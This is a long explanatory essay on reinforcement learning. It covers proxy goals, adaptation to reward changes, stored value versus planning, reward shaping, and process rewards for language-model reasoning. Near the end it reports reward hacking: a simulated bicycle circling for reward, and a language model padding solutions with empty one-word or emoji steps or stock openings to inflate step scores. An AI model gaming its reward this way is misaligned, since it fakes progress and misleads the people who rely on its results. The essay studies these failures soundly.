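Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove how a proxy can survive when exceptions are rare. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy gives the best possible result in all but a share α of the training levels. A program that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each exceptional level, so

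average loss in training ≤ α

Suppose exceptions make up a share α of the training levels, and training stops once a program is within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a program that pursues only the proxy. This could happen, for example, with exceptions in 1% of levels and training that stops within 2% of the best result. If pursuing the proxy in use loses more than C of the reward in a share β of the levels, the average loss is greater than βC. If every level in use is exceptional and the loss is more than 0.5 in each, the program loses more than half of the available reward, despite a nearly perfect score in training.

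The proof shows only that a bad result is possible, and it does not depend on stored values or on how the program learns. The program that training produces depends on what is easiest to learn, and in CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to change the outcome substantially. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found proxy goals when they trained programs on randomly drawn mazes with few exceptions. They found fewer when they repeatedly chose mazes in which the program fell furthest short of the best possible result.

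### A reward that falls from 4 to 1

A test that changes the reward can avoid this ambiguity, because the program directly experiences the change. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed such a test, modelled on experiments that distinguish planning from stored value in people and animals. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation", and the test has three stages:

1. The program learns a task with two end states on opposite sides. Reaching the first earns 4 and reaching the second earns 2, so from most places it should go to the first.
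2. The first end state now earns only 1. The program starts every episode in a small zone around it and cannot leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing outside the zone.
3. The program starts from other places, and the experimenters check which end state it heads for.

In one version, the program moved around a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, with a discount factor of 0.97. From a place ten steps from each end, the first end state is worth 4 × 0.97^10, or 2.95, and the second is worth 1.47. After the reward changes, the first is worth only 0.74. A planner given the new reward should switch to the second. A TD learner that hasn't been back to the middle since the change still stores a value of 2.95 for heading to the first.

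At this discount factor, the agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach an end state with twice the reward of the other. Changing the reward in only one place therefore reverses the best direction almost everywhere on the grid.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much more training a program needed in the third stage before it reliably went to the second end state. To calculate this measure, the *LoCA regret*, they multiplied the share of failed tests by the number of training steps between tests and added up the results. A regret of 1,000 is equivalent to failing every test for 1,000 steps, and an ideal planner has a regret of 0.

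On the grid, a program that recalculated all its values from a learned model had a regret of 0. Sarsa(λ), a TD method without a model, had a regret of about 14,900. A third program learned the same kind of model as the first but updated only the value of the state it was in. Its regret was about 1,700.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to search ahead. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, with a second end state added at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 with the best settings and as high as 6,120 with others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Doubling the number of simulations in MuZero's search from 50 to 100 per move made no substantial difference. The researchers used an independent version of MuZero, so some of its regret could be due to the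 implementation, but searching ahead did not guarantee that the program would adapt.

### Why planners failed

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test. They count a program as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible reward in the first task, and again after the change when its only new experience comes from the zone around the first end state. They used it to compare three programs that each learned a model of a small grid:

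| What the model predicts | Which stored value the program updates | Did it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | That of a randomly chosen state | Yes |
| One step ahead | That of the state it is in | No |
| Two steps ahead | That of a randomly chosen state | No |

The three programs had learned the first task about equally well. After the change, the program that updated randomly chosen states could use its model to lower the values of places it hadn't visited recently. The program that updated only its current state failed, even though its model was equally good, because it stayed inside the zone and so lowered only the values there.

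In the tests, the program mostly moved back and forth and reached neither end. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the three places just outside the zone still have their old values of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, with the highest closest to the zone, and the first place inside has a new value of 0.9. From the place worth 3.6, the program compares the values one step away, 0.9 and 3.5, and turns back. From the place worth 3.5, it compares 3.6 with 3.4 and moves back towards the zone.

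Sarsa(λ) earned more than this program because it used no model. Its stored value for stepping into the zone was as outdated as its other values, so it entered and collected the reward of 1. A little planning with outdated values can therefore do worse than no planning.

The program with the two-step model failed for another reason. Its model had learned where it usually ended up two steps after each action, and during training it had usually been heading for the first end state. Its predictions therefore reflected the old behaviour, and new experience inside the zone could not correct them elsewhere. Van Seijen and colleagues had found that predicting further ahead made this worse. In their grid, regret rose from about 1,700 with a one-step model to 24,900 with two steps and 34,800 with five.

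Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed partly because it computes new value targets only for the states it passes through. The rat that planned only as far as the chamber with the disconnected sugar supply had the same weakness, and in both cases more search helps only if it reaches the place where the reward changed.

### Old experience in the model

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on a simulated two-joint arm. The programs received only images of the arm and earned a reward for each step the arm's tip was on one of two targets. Both learned the first task, but neither adapted when one target's reward fell.

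PlaNet went to the wrong target because its model of the rewards was wrong. An outdated stored value can't be the reason, because PlaNet plans at the moment of choice and does not bootstrap from a value function.

Both programs train their models on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw samples at random. The buffer still held old experience from when the first target was worth 4. If a share x of the samples from that target are old, a model that averages them will predict a reward of

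4x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 + 3x

This is more than 2 whenever more than a third of the samples are old, so the program still prefers the wrong target if the two are equally far away. When the old share falls to a third, the targets look equally good, and the program needs more new experience before the second target looks better.

Clearing the buffer when the reward changed did not solve the problem. The program then had only samples from around the first target, and as its network learned the new reward there, it lost what it had learned about everywhere else, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. A smaller buffer keeps fewer outdated rewards but also discards information that is still correct.

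A table with a separate entry for every state doesn't have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the rest alone. Wan and colleagues came close to this with a version of Dyna, which trains stored values from a model. They used a simpler approximation than a neural network, in which learning about one state affected only a few others. The program adapted well when it also updated the values of states it had visited instead of artificial ones, but a version with neural networks did not adapt well.

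### Forgetting only what is nearby

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replay buffer that keeps the useful old experience. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest sample when it is full. This one limits the number of samples from each neighbourhood and discards the oldest sample there when a new one would exceed the limit. New samples from around the first target therefore replace old samples from the same area, and experience from the rest of the environment stays in the buffer.

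The program has to identify which states are neighbours. At the start of training, it moves around at random and trains a separate network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other, and further apart if not. The network then stays fixed.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of Dyna all adapted to the lower reward and performed close to optimally. DreamerV2 had predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the first target when it used a large ordinary buffer, as it would if half its samples from there were old. It predicted about 1 with either the new buffer or a small ordinary one, but with the small one it completely forgot the reward at the second target.

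The new buffer was also much smaller. In Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 samples at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one. In a small grid task, the deep Dyna program adapted for a while with two of the large ordinary buffers, but its performance got worse again as they filled with experience from around the first target.

DreamerV2 succeeded with a critic, so stored values can evidently follow a change in reward, even in places the program hasn't revisited, if the program keeps retraining them from an accurate model. This takes time because both the model and the values need many updates. A planner without stored values also has to update its model, but it can then use the new prediction at its next choice.

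The tests were also fairly easy. The arm took about 25 actions on average to reach a target, random movement was enough to explore the environment, and only rewards changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect that if actions began leading to different states, the program would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours. They also think longer tasks might need better planning as well as a better buffer. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) returned to the same arm tasks with other modified versions of PlaNet and Dreamer. A comparable result for DreamerV3, or any later program with a world model, is hard to find.

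### Old goals after new training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what agents pursue when training leaves the choice open. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 others on two goals in sequence, with 3 million steps of PPO for each goal. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair.

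Brown and Young scored each object for each program. The scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

Agents also kept some preference for the shape or colour of their first goal after training on a second goal that had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agents' preference for that feature, and they learned less about the new one. For instance, an agent trained to find a red ring and then a red cross would have a weaker preference for crosses than if its first goal had not been red. This resembles blocking in animals.

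These preferences survived millions of steps of further learning. CoinRun could not be used to check for this because its tests came after training had ended. But in the mazes behind this result, the new goal was the only object present during the second stage, so a program trained to reach first a black ring and then a red cross never encountered a black ring that earned nothing. Its preference, like that of a chimpanzee that never sees another chip, had no chance to fade through unrewarded visits.

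Brown and Young inferred the preferences from choices, not from the critic's output. Nobody seems to have repeated the critic analysis since 2022, although a repeat could easily have gone unnoticed inside a larger study. A useful repeat would include surplus keys in some of a program's training levels, then record how much value the critic assigns to a key when no chests are left. If that value stayed high, ambiguous training data could no longer explain it.

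A language model trained with GRPO has no critic, so a researcher would have to study its behaviour or look for something like a stored value inside the model. VAPO does use a critic, and a researcher could examine its estimates in the same way as those for the 950 images.

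## How often the world must change before storing value costs more than it saves

An animal or program that relies on stored values saves effort at every decision, but does worse when a predictor stops leading to reward. Whether the saved effort outweighs this loss depends mainly on how often the environment changes. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how.

A learner repeatedly chooses between a predictor that has always led to a reward of 1 and an option that always brings 0.5. Then the predictor stops leading to reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predictor's stored value falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. It is still 0.53 after six failures, and the seventh lowers it to 0.48, so the learner switches. By then the learner has missed out on a total reward of 3.5, because the other option would have brought 0.5 on each of those seven choices.

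A planner that notices the change at once avoids this loss, but suppose that planning costs 0.05 per decision, in time or energy that could have gone into earning reward. The two methods cost the same when changes are

3.5 ÷ 0.05 = 70

decisions apart. If changes are rarer than that, storing value is cheaper, and if they are more frequent, planning is. This assumes that the learner has fully learned the next predictor by the time that one fails too.

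### Changing one assumption at a time

In general, the break-even interval is the loss that planning avoids at each change, divided by the cost of planning one decision. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others the same.

| What changes | Loss avoided per change | Break-even interval, in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 70 |
| Planning costs 0.1 per decision | 3.5 | 35 |
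| The planner notices only after three failures | 2.0 | 40 |
| The other option is worth 0.8 | 2.4 | 48 |
| Two predictors in a row lead to the reward | 8.5 | 170 |
| Ten predictors in a row lead to the reward | 48.5 | 970 |
| All rewards are five times as large | 17.5 | 350 |
| The first wrong choice costs 500 | 500 | 10,000 |

With a better alternative, each wrong choice loses more reward, but the learner also switches sooner, so the alternative's assumed value matters fairly little. The length of the chain matters much more. A learner that chooses by the first cue needs 17 failures to switch when the chain has two cues and 97 when it has ten, in each case as many trials as it took to learn half the cue's value. However, planning further ahead also takes more effort. If planning through ten links took ten times as much effort as planning through one, the break-even interval would be 97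 decisions instead of 970.

The last row represents a loss the learner can't undo, such as walking into a trap, so learning from the first failure comes too late. If the learner would otherwise have earned 500 over its next 1,000 decisions, planning at that point is worthwhile even if the trap has only about a one-in-ten chance of ever appearing. Byrnes's worry about irreversible actions by a powerful AI is an example.

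The calculation also leaves out changes for the better. Once the predictor's value has fallen to 0.48, a learner that always takes the option with the higher stored value will never try it again. If the reward comes back, the learner loses 0.5 at every later decision, ten times what it would lose by planning, however rare changes are. It can avoid this by occasionally trying the predictor. If it did so once in every 20 decisions, it would lose an average of 0.025 per decision while the reward was absent, half what it would lose by planning. But each failed try lowers the stored value further, so the learner would need more successes before it preferred the predictor again.

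### Why a faster learning rate is not a free remedy

At a learning rate of 0.5, the predictor's value would fall to 0.25 after two failures. The loss would be 1 instead of 3.5, and storing value would be the better choice whenever changes were more than 20 decisions apart. But this holds only if rewards are the same every time, because when they vary, a fast learner also responds to random variation.

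Each update multiplies the old error in the stored value by 1 − α and adds α times the noise in the new reward. If the noise has variance σ², the variance v of the stored value settles where

v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ²

which gives v = σ² × α/(2 − α). The fraction α/(2 − α) is about 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.33 at a rate of 0.5. More experience does not reduce this noise, because the learner keeps replacing old evidence with new.

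Suppose the predictor's reward is normally distributed, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other option still brings exactly 0.5, and the learner sees the predictor's reward even when it chooses the other option. The slow learner's stored value is then below 0.5 about 1.5% of the time, and the fast learner's about 19% of the time. Whenever this happens, the learner wrongly chooses the other option and loses 0.5 on average. Noise therefore reduces the slow learner's average reward by 0.007 per decision and the fast learner's by 0.097.

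The fast learner therefore loses almost twice as much to noise as it would lose to planning, even if the environment never changes. For the slow learner, the break-even interval rises from 70 decisions to about 82, if it still loses 3.5 with each change. The fast learner does better than the slow one only when changes are less than about 28 decisions apart, and a planner that knew the true averages would then do better than both.

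A learner could raise its learning rate after a change and then lower it again, but it would first have to tell a change from bad luck. With this much noise, a reward of 0 when the learner expected 1 is not unusual, so it would need several lower-than-expected rewards before it could be fairly sure that the world had changed.

### Trusting the more certain estimate

So far the learner has either always planned or never planned. It could instead choose between planning and look-up each time, using whichever estimate is less uncertain, as Daw and colleagues suggest the brain does. In their model, each system produces a probability distribution for the value of an action, and the learner uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. If planning gives a mean of 0.2 with a variance of 0.02 and look-up gives a mean of 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, the learner uses 0.8. The variance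 measures uncertainty about the average reward, so it is zero for an action known to be rewarded exactly half the time, even though each outcome is still random.

Both systems give observations less weight as they age, because the task may have changed, so neither system ever becomes completely certain. This hurts look-up more, because look-up needs more data, but planning still picks up error at each step of search.

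With these assumptions, Daw and colleagues reproduced several findings from rats that worked for food by pressing a lever and then entering a food receptacle. After moderate training, devaluing the food reduced lever pressing, but after long training it did not. Entering the receptacle, which is one step from the food, stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training, although the evidence for this was weaker. Lever pressing also stayed sensitive when rats had two actions that produced different foods. In the model, this is because the rats spread their experience over more actions and never had enough data on any one of them for look-up to become the more certain system.

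In these experiments, the animals' actions produced food. Keefer and colleagues instead gave rats food whatever the rats did, and more training made the sign-trackers more sensitive to devaluation. The rule may therefore be a better description of how animals choose actions than of how they respond to signals.

Brain damage provides separate evidence for two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation after long training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after moderate training. Each system can apparently take over when the other is impaired.

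Like the break-even calculation, the rule favours planning when the world changes often, because frequent changes leave less relevant data. But it compares only accuracy, so the time planning takes matters only through the error that Daw and colleagues add at each step. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out that the planner in this model runs even when the learner doesn't use its result. Such a learner saves no computation by storing values, and its decisions should not become faster with practice, whereas those of rats and people do.

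### Planning when the answer is worth the wait

The alternative that Keramati and colleagues proposed puts a price on waiting. The learner works out an action's value by planning only if

VPI > R × τ

where R is the average reward it has been earning per unit of time and τ is the time that planning takes. VPI stands for *value of perfect information*, meaning the reward the learner can expect to gain from knowing the action's true value. It gains something only if the knowledge would change its choice. This happens when the option that seemed best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or when another option turns out to be better than the one that seemed best.

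Suppose a learner earns 0.5 per second and planning takes a tenth of a second, so that waiting costs 0.05, as before. The best option has a stored value of 1, and the learner's uncertainty about it is normally distributed. These are the expected gains from learning its true value:

| Standard deviation of the stored value | Gain if the other option is worth 0.5 | Gain if the other option is worth 1 |
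|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.08 |

The learner should plan only in the top row when the other option is clearly worse, but in all three rows when the two options are equally good, because even a small correction could then change which one it picks.

Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 training trials and with 240. After 40, the learner was still planning, and it stopped favouring the lever as soon as the food lost its value. In the longer training, it had stopped planning after roughly 100 trials, so devaluing the food at trial 240 had no immediate effect. As the learner went on without food, its average reward fell, so it gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of its options also moved closer together, which made the information from planning more valuable. Eventually it started planning again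 and stopped favouring the lever.

The two rules make different predictions for an animal that has had long training with two actions and two foods, one of them much better than the other. Under the certainty rule, the animal should still plan because its experience is divided between the two actions, while under the cost rule it should rely on look-up because the better choice is already obvious. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

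Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, a learner with a high average reward gives up more by taking time to plan, so it plans least when it has the most to lose from a sudden change. Telling the learner that the food is poisoned also doesn't prompt it to plan, because the news doesn't make its stored values any less certain. They acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how spoken information about a change might shift control to planning.

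They also assume that the planner always has perfect information. When a task is completely new, planning provides no information, and a learner that followed the rule would waste time it could have spent trying things out. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, which later adopted the rule, found that stored values may never come to control behavior if the assumed cost of search is too low. The break-even calculation is just as sensitive to its own assumed cost of 0.05.

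### When planning actually earns more

Both rules assume that planning gives better answers. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, tested this by simulating learners that ranged from pure look-up to pure planning on the experiment Dolan and Dayan describe, which has two choices in a row. The learners all earned about the same.

Five features of the task weakened the relation between planning and reward. The chance of reward at the second stage stayed between 25% and 75%, so the options were rarely far apart. These chances also drifted slowly enough for stored values to track them. In 30% of trials, the first choice did not lead to the stage the person had aimed for. The second stage involved another choice, which learners that plan and learners that rely on stored values made in the same way. And each outcome was only a win or no win, which gave little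 information about the current chance of winning. Changing any one of these features made little difference, but changing all five made the relation about 230 times as strong.

Kool and colleagues varied how much the chances of reward typically changed from one trial to the next. In the original task, the typical change was 2.5 percentage points, and planning brought no advantage. The advantage was greatest at 10 points when the chances stayed between 25% and 75%, and at 20 points when they could range from 0 to 100%. It shrank with larger changes.

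The simple calculation has no such upper limit because it assumes that the planner detects every change immediately. In these simulations, the planner had a correct model of which choice led where but had to learn the current rewards from experience. When rewards change very fast, what it learned on the last trial is already out of date. A planner therefore benefits from frequent change only if it can detect the changes in time.

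Kool and colleagues then tested people on a version of the task with all five features corrected. On each trial, a player saw one of two pairs of spaceships and chose a ship from that pair. In each pair, one ship always went to a red planet and the other to a purple one, where the player could win or lose a few points. After a win on the red planet, a planner would choose the ship that went there from whichever pair appeared next, while a learner that relied on look-up would favor the red-planet ship only in the pair it had just used.

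After exclusions, the analysis covered 381 people, about half of whom had played the original task. A weight between 0 and 1 summarised how much each person planned:

| | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on planning | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between planning and reward above chance | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial with no planning | 0.52 | 0.58 |
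| Predicted reward per trial with full planning | 0.525 | 1.25 |

People planned more in the task where planning earned more reward. But the new task also introduced losses and removed the unreliable first step, and Kool and colleagues accept that either change might have encouraged planning without people weighing its benefits against the effort. The correlation between planning and reward might also reflect attention, since people who plan more may be more attentive in general.

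### Whether people respond to stakes

Larger rewards should encourage planning if the effort it takes stays the same. In the table, multiplying all rewards by five raised the break-even interval between changes from 70 decisions to 350, so a learner should be willing to plan even when changes are fairly rare.

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested whether people plan more when more is at stake. They told players at the start of each trial whether its rewards would be normal or five times as large. In the new task, where planning earns more reward, 98 people planned more when the stakes were high, and the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 to 0.87. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. In the original task, where planning doesn't earn more, 100 people showed no significant change.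 The effect of stakes differed significantly between the two experiments.

High stakes made choices less random in both experiments, including the one with the original task, so players were trying harder to pick whatever they thought was best. But high stakes increased planning only where it helped, which counts against the idea that large rewards automatically trigger planning.

The certainty rule does not predict this, because multiplying the rewards doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate. Kool, Cushman and Gershman argue in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the rule based on the value of information can't immediately explain it either. That rule could perhaps be extended, since five times the reward makes a correct choice worth five times as much. But it assumes a perfectly informed planner in every task, so it would wrongly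 predict more planning in the original task too.

Kool and colleagues also raise a problem of infinite regress. A learner trying to avoid unnecessary computation defeats its purpose if it does a demanding calculation to decide whether to compute. Keramati and colleagues reply that their calculation is quick because it needs only averages and variances that the learner has already stored.

Kool and colleagues favour an alternative in which the brain keeps a running record of how much reward planning and look-up have each brought in a given task, and subtracts a fixed penalty for the effort of planning. This avoids the regress, but the record is itself a stored value, attached to a way of deciding instead of to a cue, and it can go out of date in the same way. A learner that has spent years in a stable environment will have learned that planning isn't worth the effort, and may be slow to start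 planning when the environment changes.

All this work depends on dividing behaviour between two systems. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, say this division has had many benefits but warn that it can distort the questions researchers ask. For example, a person's weight on planning could be low because they are looking up stored values, or because they are planning carefully with a mistaken idea of how the task works. Researchers can't tell which from the weight alone, and the two problems would call for different remedies.

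### When a limited learner does better with the wrong reward

So far, we have treated pursuing a predictor for its own sake as a drawback that the learner accepts so that its decisions take less computation. A stronger claim is that a learner with limited abilities can earn more of the true reward if its built-in reward signal favours something other than that reward.

The argument comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, who ask which reward signal evolution would give an animal. They judge a signal by the evolutionary success it leads to across a range of environments. If F is true success, and P(e) is the probability of finding oneself in environment e, the best signal r is the one that maximises

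Σ P(e) × F(a learner trained on r in e)

True success is one of the candidates for r, so the best signal does at least as well on average as using true success. For a learner with no limits, it can't do better, because such a learner already achieves as much true success as possible. A different signal can improve on true success only if it makes up for something the learner does badly, such as looking ahead.

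In one example, a learner considers only the immediate result of each action. At each step it can eat a crumb worth 0.1 or pick up a key worth nothing, and a key lets it open a chest worth 1 on the next step. Trained on the true reward, it always eats crumbs and earns 10 over 100 steps. If picking up a key also earns a built-in bonus of 0.2, the learner prefers a key to a crumb and the chest to another key, so it opens 50 chests and earns 50 in true reward. A learner that looked two steps ahead would do this without the bonus.

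The result is different where there are no chests:

| Reward signal | True reward with chests | True reward without chests |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 10 | 10 |
| True reward plus a bonus for keys | 50 | 0 |

The bonus for keys helps on average if more than 20% of environments contain chests. It therefore suits only a certain range of environments, which a designer has to know or evolution has to select for. If chests later become rare, a learner with the bonus does worse than one without it.

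A built-in bonus is also harder to get rid of than a stored value. If the learner had instead stored a value of 1 on keys, with a learning rate of 0.1, it would value keys less than a crumb after 22 of them had led to nothing, and it would lose 2.2 units of reward in all. With the bonus, it loses 10 units in every 100 steps for as long as it lives, because experience changes its predictions but not which things trigger its reward signal.

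This also blurs the boundary between a primary reward and a proxy. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that rewards for doing something for its own sake and rewards for an external result lie along a continuum. Even a taste for sugar is a proxy for evolutionary success. It served animals well where sweet things were scarce and nourishing, but a person surrounded by cheap sweets doesn't lose it after learning that they are bad for the teeth.

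## Whether the savings can be kept without the proxy goals

The built-in bonus for keys rewarded a short-sighted learner for every key, whether or not the key brought it closer to a chest. A designer could instead base the bonus on changes in expected reward. The learner would then gain a bonus when its expected reward rose and lose it again when its expected reward fell.

### Paying for progress instead of position

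In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote their account of the first experiments, in which the program received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to it and then 60 metres back, so the program collected a reward on every lap without making any net progress.

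Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives this bonus on top of the true reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it, whatever potentials the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

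Suppose states A and B are neighbours with potentials of 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. Going from A to B pays 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and returning pays 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The return comes one step later, so the discounted total for the loop is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. Now suppose that B also has an exit to a goal worth 4, which ends the episode. These are the totals for a learner that starts at A:

| Bonus | Go to B, then the goal | Circle between A and B for ever |
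|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0 |
| Flat bonus of 1 on reaching B | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Potential-based | 3.6 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the agent gets more reward by circling than by reaching the goal. The formula also needs the discount factor, because with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) alone, the agent would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 from each loop. The deduction comes one step after the gain, so it is discounted.

The formula works for any path because it adds each state's potential when the learner arrives and subtracts it when the learner leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The first is the same for every policy. The designer should set the last to 0, or the learner could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

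### A bonus that works like a head start

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials as its stored values. For many common ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically.

This explains both the saving and the risk. On the chain of ten cues, TD learning took 97 trials to bring the first cue halfway to its true value. A learner that started with a value of 0.8 for every cue would be past halfway before its first trial. If the potentials are wrong, the learner needs data to unlearn them, as it would for any outdated value, but the error fades with experience.

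A potential would work better than the bonus for keys. Suppose holding at least one key has a potential of 0.2, and delay doesn't matter. The short-sighted learner earns 0.2 for picking up a key, which is more than the 0.1 it earns for a crumb. It then earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for opening a chest, so it still opens 50 chests in 100 steps. Where there are no chests, a second key earns nothing, so the learner picks up one key and then eats crumbs, for a true reward of 9.9 instead of the 0 it gets with the bonus.

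However, this depends on how the designer defines the potential. If each key added 0.2, the short-sighted learner would collect keys for all 100 steps. Eating crumbs would still be the best policy, because the learner would lose the bonus for unused keys at the end, but it considers only the next step and wouldn't foresee that loss. The theorem covers which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that a limited learner will find it.

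The guarantee for potential-based bonuses also assumes that the learner still receives the true reward in full. With the bonus alone, every policy would earn the same total from a given start, so there would be nothing to learn. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that differ from training. A CoinRun program trained with such a bonus could still ignore a coin that had moved, because only varied training levels can show whether the coin or the wall matters.

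### The same wrong value as a baseline and as a target

An actor-critic program can limit the harm from wrong stored values by changing how the actor uses them. The actor can wait for the rewards that follow an action and subtract the stored value of the state it was in, which serves as a *baseline*. Or it can use the stored value of the next state as a *bootstrapped target*, in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet.

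Suppose an actor goes left or right with equal probability, and left earns 1 while right earns 0. In the standard *policy-gradient* update, going left raises the actor's preference for left by half of (reward − baseline), and going right lowers it by half of that quantity:

| Baseline | Change after going left | Change after going right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
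| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |

A baseline of 10 is absurd here, but the average change is still correct because a baseline that is the same for both actions cancels out. The baseline does add noise, though. The actor's preference swings by almost 5 on each trial but moves only 0.25 on average, so the actor needs far more trials to learn.

Now suppose that going right leads to a room that once held a reward of 2 and is now empty, but the critic still stores a value of 2 for it. An actor that uses this value as its target will treat right as worth 2 and left as worth 1. Its preference for left then falls by 0.25 on average, whatever the baseline. Until the critic's value comes down, more trials make the actor more likely to choose the empty room.

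Using stored values only as baselines therefore stops outdated values from misdirecting the actor's training, but it loses most of the saving in data. The company with 100 web pages would again have to wait for each design's own sales, without pooling data from visitors who reach the checkout. A baseline removes only the variation that was predictable before the action, and most of the variation in sales comes after the click. This method also requires a separate actor, so a learner that chooses by comparing stored values can't use it.

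GRPO uses its group average as a baseline in this way. PPO is usually a compromise, mixing actual rewards with the critic's predictions.

### Scoring each step of a solution

Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, many developers have looked for ways to reward good steps individually. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Some developers train it on people's judgements of whether each step is correct. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, labels the steps automatically. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on whether those completions reach the right answer.

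A scorer trained this way estimates the chance of eventual success, so its score is a kind of stored value. Rewarding a model for high scores turns a predictor of success into a primary reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using labels like Math-Shepherd's. A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned its score of up to 1, so six empty steps scored at 0.98 earned more than a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. One solution earned about 146, so it must have had more than 140 steps. Even steps scored at 0.12 or 0.13 added to the total.

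Gao and colleagues then tested two ways of limiting the total. With *Clip*, they subtracted a threshold from each score and replaced any positive result with 0, so steps that scored below the threshold lost reward and the rest gained none. With *Delta*, they gave each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's. Successive scores cancel when these rewards are added, so the total from any step onwards is at most 1.

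| Reward during training | Problems solved in the MATH test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five rounds of training, because performance got worse after that. The two limits prevented this decline, but the step scores then added less than a percentage point to the results of training on correct answers alone. For the strongest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters, the gain was 0.2 points.

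Delta looks like the formula of Ng and colleagues, which subtracts the current state's potential from the next state's, but it has the opposite sign. The sign matters because Delta's total still includes the first step's score, so the best policy can change. With these rewards, a model could increase its total by raising its first step's score from 0 to 1, even if its accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. In practice, the scores of first steps probably differ by much less than 1.

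### Paying for progress or for the worst step

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) based the reward for each step on how much it changed the chance of a correct answer. They estimated this chance by having a second model, the *prover*, finish solutions from before and after the step. If the prover would succeed 90% of the time in both cases, the step gets no reward. If the reward were the chance itself, that step would get 0.9. When Setlur and colleagues tried this second reward, their model learned to start every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never stopped doing so.

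In tests on models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding progress as well as the final answer took about one-sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as rewarding the final answer alone. It also raised final accuracy by more than 7 percentage points.

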